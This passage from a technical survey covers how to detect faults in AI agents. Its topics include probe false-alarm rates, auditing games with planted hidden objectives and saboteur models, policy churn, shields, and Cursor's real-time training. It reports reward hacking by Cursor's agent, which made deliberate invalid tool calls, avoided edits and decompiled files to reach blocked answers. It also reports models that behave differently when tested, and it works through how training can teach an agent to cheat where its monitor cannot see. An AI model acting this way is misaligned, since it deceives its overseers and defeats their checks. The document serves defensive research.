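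The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one AI agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. A probe read the second agent's internal activity before each call to the model. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. In the test conversations, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked it, and 24% of its flags were correct. About 2% of the calls in this test were leaks. If only one call in 10,000 were a leak, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 0.15% of flags would be correct.

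The false alarm rate per call determines the workload if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if a flag stops the agent, operators need to know how many conversations contain at least one false alarm. In Raghav's test, the conversations in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of them contained a false alarm. To reduce that to about one in twenty, Raghav had to raise the threshold until the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaking conversations. Requiring a text-based check on the same input to agree with the probe did not help, since the best pairing caught 9.

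### Why an average score can mislead

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, as they did for the deception probes. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that produce far too many false alarms. A detector that scores every harmful action above 92% of normal actions but below the other 8% has an AUC of 0.92. But if its threshold is set for a 5% false alarm rate, it catches no harmful actions, because 8% of normal actions score higher than all of them.

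Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an agent that had received a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The probe used the agent's internal activity to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Its AUC was 0.92 for single attempts. Gao then treated ten attempts at the same task as one case and set a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt.

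AUC and recall at a fixed false alarm rate can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test on another data set, Gao changed a probe's training to focus on low false alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall rose from 78% to 81% at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms. For operators who already know how many false alarms they can handle, recall at that rate is more useful than AUC.

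Setting a low false alarm rate reliably takes many normal cases. Suppose operators collect m independent normal cases and put the threshold at the highest score among them. The chance that the true false alarm rate is still above a limit α is at most

(1 − α)^m

To be 95% sure that a detector's false-alarm rate is no more than 5%, testers need 59 independent normal cases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 0.1% they need 2,995, and for 0.001% almost 300,000. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent cases. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent normal cases, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

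The normal cases used to set the threshold must also resemble those the detector will be used on. For another of Gao's probes, a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% on the test cases. Raghav found that a threshold chosen on the probe's training conversations flagged 29% of harmless test conversations instead of about 5%.

### Planted faults

To measure recall, operators need known failures. If a detector catches 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Catching 90 out of 100 narrows the interval to between 82% and 95%. Few organisations have 100 recorded failures of the same kind, and waiting for that many to occur is undesirable.

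Researchers create failures on purpose to test detectors. They can add harmful actions to a log, or they can train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask investigators to find it. They call the flawed model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans, and they call the search an "auditing game".

In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it. The exercise also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Those messages may reveal things the model learned to hide when answering as an assistant.

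Human investigators can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare methods. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a follow-up that used AI agents instead. A single agent found the flaw in only 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended heavily on tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data. Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on new flaws.

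*AuditBench* extends the method to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each model, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to train the models not to admit them. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

| What the investigator could use | Runs in which a guess was right |
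|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from a standard set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The investigator did worse with some tools than with none because the tools distracted it. The honesty tool, for example, often made models confess to faults they didn't have. Results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. All 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator is allowed ten guesses, so these figures resemble recall and are of little use for estimating the rate of false alarms.

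Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A human auditor who didn't know which models were harmless had two hours to judge them, and identified all five correctly. However, an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still have a one-in-four chance of accusing neither of these two.

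The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the other two's incriminating conversations, but these barely changed the average scores. In a hypothetical example, if 20 out of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage instead of 1, the average rises by less than 0.09. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which are more informative than the average when misbehaviour is rare.

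### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and the team suggests that future studies could use subtler sabotage, models trained to conceal it, and models that recognise when someone is testing them.

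Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules. On average, the models scored 86% as high as the original on a conversation test and 47% as high on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. An investigator could notice this damage without finding the flaw.

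Planting a flaw in a model can damage the model in ways that also make the flaw harder to find. One tool that Wang and colleagues tested, the logit lens, reads likely words from a model's middle layers. Across 19 models, it worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Planted flaws can therefore make a detector look either worse or better than it would be on natural ones.

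Wang and colleagues suggest training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of only examples to imitate, then moving the model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A smaller q keeps the model more natural but weakens the flaw, so researchers have to check both. They should also include models without the flaw that have been retrained in some other way, as Treutlein and colleagues did. Otherwise a detector could score well just by detecting retraining.

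Even with these precautions, nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble the natural ones that matter most. If a detector misses an obvious planted flaw, that is a good reason to doubt it, unless the training used to plant the flaw damaged the signal the detector reads. Finding the planted flaw is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a natural one.

### What a report on a detector should state

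Gao lists eight things that define a claim about a detector. The studies above show why each one matters.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the detector predicts | Raghav's probe also flagged permitted disclosures, so it detected sharing more than rule-breaking |
| What information was available | In Yang's data, 126 of 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a giveaway word, so Yang hid them from the judges |
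| Overlap between training and test cases | In one data set that Gao used, 207 of 969 test requests also appeared in the training data |
| When the score is ready | One call before the leak, the AUC of Raghav's probe fell from 0.96 to 0.75 in development tests |
| What counts as one case | A 5% false alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts |
| How a simpler detector does | A basic text classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 in Raghav's test, against 0.98 for the probe |
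| How the operators set the threshold | Thresholds set on unsuitable cases gave far more false alarms than intended |
| What the detector and its alarms cost | Stopping an agent is more disruptive than reviewing one call |

Yang's study suggests that a test report should also state how it counts answers of "review" and which model version ran. Some judges answered "review" instead of allowing or blocking an action, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether this counted as a catch or a miss. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges was a different version from the one requested, and in 36 of those batches the switch was visible only in the version recorded with each call.

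None of the four settings Gao examined met the full standard for a working alarm. Two had too few test cases, so the result doesn't show that such alarms can't work.

Finally, a report should give the number of cases behind each rate and the proportion of test cases that were failures, so that readers can redo the arithmetic for their own systems. If an organisation's agents perform only 10,000 actions a day and 10 are out of bounds, the detector from the opening example would raise 9 real and 10 false alarms, which one person could review in under two hours.

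## Why detection weakens when the system keeps learning

Test results show how a detector performed on one version of a system. If developers keep training the system while people use it, that version may be replaced within hours. Kieseberg and colleagues' caveat about reinforcement learning concerns this case. How much the detector weakens depends on how much each update changes the system and on what the detector relies on.

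### How much one update changes

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single training update changes the preferred move of agents that play Atari video games. Such an agent estimates how much reward each possible move will bring and prefers the move with the highest estimate. The researchers compared each agent with a copy that was one update older, using game states from the agent's own records. The preferred move differed in about 9% of states for an agent called DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. They call this rapid change policy churn.

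The team asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it takes to change the preferred move in 10% of states. Their median estimate was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

For a policy that chooses its moves partly at random, the change in one state is

change = ½ × sum over all moves of |new probability − old probability|

If an agent used to go left 70% of the time and right 30%, and now goes left 60% and right 40%, the change is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. For an agent that always plays its preferred move, the change is 1 if that move is different now and 0 if it is the same.

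One update can affect so many states because they all share the same network weights. Suppose an agent values going left at w × x, where x describes the state and w is a weight, currently 1. In a state with x = 2, left is worth 2.0 and right is worth 2.1, so the agent prefers right. Training on a different state, with x = 1, then raises w to 1.1. Left is now worth 2.2 in the first state, and the agent's preference switches although the update used no data from that state. (The figures are invented.)

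*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) shows that the side effects of training updates can compound. An update shifts the agent's value estimates and its choices in states outside the training batch, and these shifts bias the next update.

Churn also continues after performance stops improving. In games where DoubleDQN's score had levelled off, each update still changed its preferred move in about 5% of states.

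If switches were independent, a description of the agent's behaviour would soon be out of date. At 9% per update, the share of states with no switch would fall to 39% after 10 updates and 15% after 20 (0.91ⁿ after n updates).

That calculation overstates the effect, because the same states tend to switch repeatedly. Suppose all the switching happens in 30% of states, each of which switches in 30% of updates. An average of 9% of states still switch per update, but after 10 updates about 71% have never switched. Measurements on R2D2 fit this pattern. The share of states with a different preferred move rose quickly and then generally settled between 20% and 60%, so the agent differed from the original only slightly more after 100 updates than after 20.

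Many switches are also harmless. Schaul and colleagues examined a toy game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. Late in training, most switches happened while the ball was still high and several moves worked equally well. Switches became rarer in states where the move determined whether the paddle caught the ball.

The percentages also don't carry over to language models. DoubleDQN has 1.7 million weights and picks from at most 18 moves, and each of its updates uses only 32 recorded moves, which makes the updates noisy. Tang and Berseth found churn in other kinds of reinforcement learning too, including a method that developers have used on language models, but their tests used games and simulated robots. The Atari results are good evidence that a policy can change while its score stays stable, but they don't show how much of a coding agent's behaviour changes between releases.

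### Proofs and explanations that expire

A proof that a policy is safe has to hold in every state it covers, so it can fail for an updated policy that is harmful in just one of those states. Suppose a policy sets a steering command of w × x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the command must never exceed 1. With w = 0.95, the largest possible command is 0.95, so engineers can prove that the policy stays within the limit. If an update raises w to 1.02, the command exceeds the limit when x is above about 0.98. The original proof is still correct for w = 0.95, but it doesn't apply to the updated policy.

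Further learning affects the proofs about neural networks that Kouskoulas and colleagues attempted, and barrier certificates that engineers checked for one policy. It doesn't affect the controller monitor from ModelPlex, whose proof isn't tied to one policy. The payroll rule also still works after an update, since it refers only to refusals, approvals and attempts. Rules about actions are therefore the most durable detectors for a system that keeps learning, although a later version may find a harmful action that the rules allow.

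An explanation can become outdated even when the decision it explains stays the same. The small model used earlier to illustrate attributions, f = x₁ + x₂, output 2.1 for x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1.2. Suppose training changes it to f = 0.2x₁ + 1.6x₂. The output is still 2.1, but the SHAP score for x₁ has changed from +0.40 to +0.08, and the score for x₂ from −0.30 to −0.48. An engineer who relied on the old scores would greatly overestimate how much x₁ now matters.

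Software can recalculate those scores for each version, but repeating the human work based on the old scores takes more effort. That work includes looking through groups of heatmaps and deciding which patterns make sense. Engineers also have to retest their probes on each version.

Keeping the exact version of the model that made each decision also becomes harder. Kieseberg and colleagues warn that versioning becomes a "management nightmare" when a model changes constantly and handles large amounts of data. If nobody kept the version that made a decision, an explanation calculated from a later version may give the wrong reason for it.

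### The moving baseline

Statistical detectors rely on a baseline, but training is supposed to change behaviour. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives an example from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the company trains it on whether users accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

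0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. An alarm for a drop in suggestions would have flagged this improvement as a fault.

Operators can avoid such alarms by taking a new baseline from each version, but then they can miss a slow decline. Suppose an agent's failure rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each version. If a new version comes every five hours, the rate reaches 3% after 20 versions, or just over four days, although no version is much worse than the one before. By the law for detection delay given earlier, a CUSUM test that allows one false alarm per 100,000 decisions would need about 235,000 labelled decisions to detect a single step from 1% to 1.1%.

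Operators face the same choice between an old and a new reference sample with WATCH, attribution monitors and any alarm threshold they set from a sample of normal cases. Monitoring based on an old sample flags intended changes as suspicious, but a new sample may already contain the fault.

### New states and tests that change the learner

A system whose policy changes also encounters new states. The ride-hailing company Lyft has used a system that learns while it matches drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches available later. A detector for unfamiliar states may therefore raise an alarm because the system has found a better strategy, developed a fault, or received a surge of ride requests after a concert.

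The agent must reach some new states in order to learn, so suppressing them isn't an easy solution. Reinforcement-learning agents usually make occasional random moves to discover better ones. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN often learned well without such moves, because churn supplied enough variety. When they removed the random moves and also made the agent act on an older copy of its network, refreshed only once every 7,500 training updates, performance collapsed in most games.

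Distance detectors, autoencoders and dynamics models learned what is normal from earlier data, so they work less well when the system reaches new states. New states can also put a machine outside the operating conditions that its developers tested. A written operating condition still works as a check there if the system can measure it.

Testing a system that keeps learning might also change it. Security testers often use fuzzing, which means feeding a program random or malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Kieseberg and colleagues warn that fuzzing a reinforcement-learning system might change and damage its model, and would show only that a model fed garbage produces garbage. Other tests that need unusual inputs, such as staged temptations, planted faults or moving the coin in the coin-collecting game, could damage the model in the same way.

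They argue this without reporting an experiment. It applies only if the test inputs enter the training data, which engineers can prevent by testing a separate copy. But the churn measurements make the concern plausible, since DoubleDQN's preferences shifted in 9% of states after updates that each used only 32 recorded moves. Kieseberg and colleagues add that the people who steer the learning are also a risk, because they influence what the system becomes. When a company trains on its users' reactions, these people include every user whose reactions it collects.

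### Abrupt shifts under a faulty reward

Trends from one version of a system to the next may not warn operators of a coming fault, because behaviour can change abruptly as systems become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They separately measured performance on the true objective that each reward stood in for. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those five the agents' behaviour changed abruptly.

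One agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down. But the average commute became longer because the stopped car never arrived. An operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement.

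The team found these abrupt shifts by comparing networks of different sizes, each trained separately, so the shifts are weaker evidence about what happens when one network keeps training. The team did vary the length of training in the Atari game, where the reward and the true objective improved together at first, and then the true objective fell while the reward kept rising.

Pan and colleagues also tested detectors. They gave each one a trusted policy, usually a small network whose behaviour people had found acceptable, and asked it to flag bad policies. The detector measured how much the two policies' action probabilities differed at each step of a run. One version averaged the differences, while another took the range between the largest and the smallest. The table gives the AUC:

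| Setting and fault in the reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed counted only near the ramp | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Neither detector worked on every task, and a third, which averaged a different measure of distance, scored 0.452 on the pandemic task. Each score rests on only 10 to 23 policies, so small differences between scores mean little. The agents were also tiny by present standards, and the detectors were meant as a starting point for other researchers. The method is also weaker for a system that keeps learning, because harmless changes and real improvements move the system away from the trusted policy too.

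### When a detector feeds the reward

Developers with a detector may want to train the system to stop setting it off. Pan and colleagues suggest this to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the training will optimise the policy against the detector.

Suppose an agent can cheat openly, which a monitor catches 90% of the time, or in a hidden way, which it catches 10% of the time. Cheating earns 1, getting caught costs 2, and honest work earns 0.5. The expected rewards are

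open cheating: 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8

hidden cheating: 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8

Training therefore favours hidden cheating over open cheating and honest work. If 80 of every 100 cheats are open at the start, the monitor catches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of them. Once all are hidden, it catches 10%. With 100 cheats a day, alarms fall from 74 to 10. This looks like success, but the agent cheats as often as before. The result depends on these numbers. If the monitor also caught 90% of hidden cheats, honest work would earn the highest average reward, and training would favour it, as the developers wanted.

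This mechanism can weaken any detector with a blind spot that the policy can reach, including probes and outcome tests as well as the chain-of-thought monitors discussed earlier. A rule that blocks a specific command will still block it, but training may lead the agent to another command with the same effect.

Developers can cause a milder version of the problem without putting the detector in the reward. If they discard every version that raises an alarm and release the rest, any faulty version they release is one the detector missed. Repeating this selection makes a clean test result weaker evidence of safety.

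### Cursor's five-hour updates

Several of these problems appear in the training of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for programmers. (SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Engadget, 2026).) *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' work.

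Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor's software turns users' reactions into rewards, and a training program adjusts all the model's weights. The company then runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short so that all or nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. The company says older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

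The company reported that the method improved Composer 1.5 in a comparison on live users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

The training also produced two forms of reward hacking. One involved invalid tool calls, which Composer sometimes made when, for example, it tried to read a file. Cursor originally left these cases out of the training data, so a failed attempt at a hard task could earn a negative reward but an invalid call could not. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. A monitor that used the same filtered data would have missed the fault, because the filter removed the cases that showed it.

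The other fault was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, so no single one proved a fault. But the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

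A simple statistical check worked here, and the editing rate was visible without anyone labelling questions as needless. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the decline lasted before someone noticed or how many versions it affected. It also took human judgement to tell this fall in activity from the intended fall in Tab's suggestions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with because they notice when their work isn't done, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score. Each attempted hack then serves as a bug report. The argument is convincing for faults that annoy people, such as a broken tool call, but less so for faults that users can't see or don't mind, such as a security hole in code that appears to work.

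Five hours is also short compared with the delays of statistical tests. The CUSUM test described earlier needed 875 labelled decisions to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 3%. A service that makes 1,000 decisions a day makes only about 208 with each version. If a new version introduces the fault, the score typically reaches about 2.7 before the next release, below the alarm threshold of 11.5. The operators can carry the score over between versions, but then the alarm comes during the fifth version, and they still have to find out which one introduced the fault. If the fault disappears after one version, they will probably never get an alarm.

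Larger services have less trouble collecting enough decisions. A service needs 4,200 decisions a day to collect 875 in five hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so it collects 875 in a fraction of a second. Services that large are limited by the supply of labels. If reviewers have to judge each decision, even a huge service may have only a few hundred judgements per version.

Setting an alarm threshold also requires cases. If operators use all 208 decisions as normal examples and set the threshold at the highest score among them, they can be 95% confident only that the false alarm rate is below about 1.4%. By the time they have collected those decisions, the version they calibrated for is due for replacement.

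Two of Cursor's plans would make these numbers worse. The company is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would mean fewer decisions for each version. It also expects agents to work for hours before a user responds, whereas feedback now usually arrives within an hour.

Testing before release helps, but a small risk in each release adds up over many releases. A company that releases a new version every five hours releases 144 in 30 days. Suppose 5% of new versions have a serious fault and the tests miss 10% of those (both figures are invented). Each release then has a 0.5% chance of having a serious fault, and the chance of at least one faulty release in the month is 1 − 0.995¹⁴⁴, or about 51%.

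The model may also behave differently in tests than it does for users. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

Reward hacking appeared again in a later model, this time in simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which software deletes a feature from a program and the model has to rewrite it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds using AI monitoring agents, and says that the model's workarounds became more sophisticated as it became more capable.

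### The case for continued learning

Some researchers think that freezing a system is the greater mistake. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed agent should never stop learning if two conditions hold: its surroundings are too complex for it to master in advance, and it still receives a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. A program that plays checkers perfectly can stop, because that game is solved. Most deployed systems, they argue, face a world that keeps changing for four reasons:

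- the agent's own actions change it, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes;
- outside conditions change, for instance with the seasons or as a machine wears out;
- people change the goals, perhaps after a new regulation;
- situations arise that never occurred in training.

In 2021, for example, Lyft began updating the system that matches drivers with riders based on the results of its own matches. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, which brought in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Lyft's engineers acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the global launch, they tested the system by repeatedly switching between it and other policies in live use.

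Behdin and colleagues also reject the view that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly. They argue that such a policy either degrades or depends on people to step in, and that both carry risks. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy eventually failed while one that kept learning maintained its performance. Proofs about a frozen system's policy still hold, but operators need to watch for change because conditions can drift from those under which engineers tested the system.

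However, their evidence is mainly about performance. Increases in rides and accepted suggestions don't measure how many faults went unnoticed. Their argument also applies only where the reward signal can be trusted, which is hard to know, as Composer's broken tool calls show. Cursor had a plentiful signal from real users, but a filter in the data gave Composer an incentive to fail on purpose.

Behdin and colleagues ask for safeguards, including continual monitoring and fallback policies that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly. But they advise treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". This would make it harder to establish which version caused an incident.

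They accept that periodic retraining is also a form of adaptation, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, which limits how quickly the system can respond to change. That delay helps anyone who has to detect faults, because it leaves time to test a new version before it replaces the old one.

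## Keeping detection valid from one update to the next

Developers who leave time between updates can test each version, compare it with the last one and recalibrate their detectors. They have to repeat this work with every update, but they can avoid some of it by checking the system's actions instead of its policy.

### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks a learning system's unsafe actions before they take effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two designs. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions from the learner's options before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The controller monitor in the braking example acts like a post-posed shield when it replaces a command to accelerate with braking, whereas a preemptive shield would have left the robot with only the option to brake.

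Engineers compute a shield from a safety rule and a model of the surroundings. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes this as solving a game. Suppose a robot must stay off square C, and square B is so icy that any move from it could end on C. The program marks C as unsafe, then B, and continues until there are no more squares to mark. The shield blocks every move that could lead to a marked square, so the robot can't enter B even though B is harmless.

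Like the controller monitor, a shield doesn't depend on the policy, so it stays valid after every update. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software automatically generates a model of a small grid game and computes the shield from it once, before training. For a real warehouse, someone has to write the model and check that it is right.

Large environments are a problem because the program has to analyse every action in every state the system could reach. A shield can instead look a few steps ahead while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues say this calculation has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for the result.

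A shield also protects only while it is switched on. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. This is another reason to log both the proposed and executed actions. Suppose a shield corrects 2 of every 1,000 actions before an update and 40 afterwards (invented figures). The robot still hits nothing, but the jump in corrections is a warning that the new policy may be less safe. With a preemptive shield, operators see this jump only if they also log what the policy would have chosen from the full list of actions.

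### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, apply the two ModelPlex monitors to a system that learns while it acts. They call the method justified speculative control. Each step works as follows:

1. The model monitor compares the last movement with what the mathematical model allows.
2. If the movement fits, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits.
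3. If it doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action.
4. The learner acts, observes the result and updates itself.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, the learner never reaches an unsafe state during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

The restrictions are lifted when something is wrong because the permitted actions are proven safe only in the model. If the robot's brakes are weaker than in the model and it may only brake, it will hit the wall. A robot that may try anything might steer away, though there is no proof that it will.

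They tested the method on a simulated car that must follow another without hitting it. The controller monitor always lets the car widen the gap, but lets it close the gap only if enough room would remain. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting positions, leaving out those where even full braking would end in a crash. In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5% chance of suddenly moving the cars two units closer together. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

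| Simulated world | Monitors | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Sudden jumps | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Sudden jumps | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The zero in the first row is what the proof predicts, but the car with monitors lost the car ahead from 96% of starting positions. According to the paper's text, it fell behind significantly less often than the car without monitors, but by the paper's own figures it did so more than five times as often. The car without monitors was also a weak comparison, because it crashed from 82% of positions. The experiments support the safety proof, but they don't show that a learner restricted in this way learns to do its task well.

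A variant of the method rewards the learner for returning to conditions that fit the model. At the highest level of disturbance, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

The main weakness is that a changing policy can take the system into situations the model doesn't cover. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a learned model predicts too optimistically. Handwritten models may have a similar problem. Suppose the robot's model assumes a dry floor, and the shortest route crosses a patch that is often wet. Early policies happen to avoid the patch, so the model's predictions hold for months. Then an updated policy takes the shortest route. The controller monitor approves every action because it calculates braking distances for a dry floor, and the model monitor raises the alarm only once the robot has begun to slide.

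In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe a partial remedy in which the learner has several candidate models and must obey the controller monitors of every model that its observations haven't ruled out. If the candidates assume braking of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s at first needs 4.62 m of room before it may accelerate. If braking then slows it from 2 to 1.8 m/s in 0.1 seconds, the learner can rule out the two weaker candidates. The next time the robot is moving at 2 m/s, it needs only 1.31 m. But the guarantee holds only if an accurate model remains among the candidates. If the floor becomes wet later, the learner has already discarded the model that would have fitted.

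### Testing and releasing in batches

Developers can also collect changes into a batch, freeze the result as a checkpoint and test it before release. Zhou and colleagues describe three checks: whether the new version runs correctly, whether it fixes the problem it was meant to fix, and whether it still succeeds where the old version did. For the last check, developers need to run every version on the same set of situations.

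Reusing the same situations makes a small decline easier to detect. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 2,000 situations and the new one fails 32. If the two versions were tested on different situations, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about 5% of the time. If they were tested on the same situations, developers can look only at those where the result changed. Suppose the new version fixed 2 failures and introduced 14. If the update were harmless, at least 14 of the 16 changes would be for the worse only about 0.2% of the time.

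Policy churn weakens this test. If the new version fixed 18 failures and introduced 30, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

After the tests, developers can give the new version a small share of the work and increase that share if nothing goes wrong. This helps most when outcomes arrive late. Suppose a service makes 100,000 decisions a day, reviewers learn the outcomes a day later, and an update has raised the failure rate from 1% to 3%. A full release causes 2,000 extra failures before the first outcome arrives, while a release to 5% of users causes 100. But evidence about the new version also accumulates at a twentieth of the speed.

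If something goes wrong, operators can return to the last good version if they saved it with its alarm thresholds and probes. They may need to go back several versions, because an alarm can arrive long after the update that introduced the fault. Restoring an earlier policy can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and it can't recall an email that the system has already sent.

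### Comparing two checkpoints directly

A fixed test set reveals only changes in situations that somebody thought to include. Researchers have therefore developed model diffing, which compares two models to find what changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) stresses that this method doesn't require knowing what to look for, and extends it to models with different designs.

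Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, has published preliminary results on a way to bring out rare changes. Goodfire exaggerates the difference that training made to a language model's score for each possible next token:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

Suppose the model has two possible continuations, and training raised the chance of the harmful one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 (invented figures). With α = 2, the amplified model produces it about 9% of the time, so a tester would need about 11 samples on average, instead of 1,000, to see it. Users never interact with the amplified model, so the tester still has to find out how often the released version produces the harmful continuation.

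Other methods compare the internal activity of the old and new versions. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of patterns for both versions and how strongly each version uses each pattern. Training may have added a pattern that is strong in the new version and almost absent from the old one. Someone then has to read the texts that activate the pattern to work out what it means.

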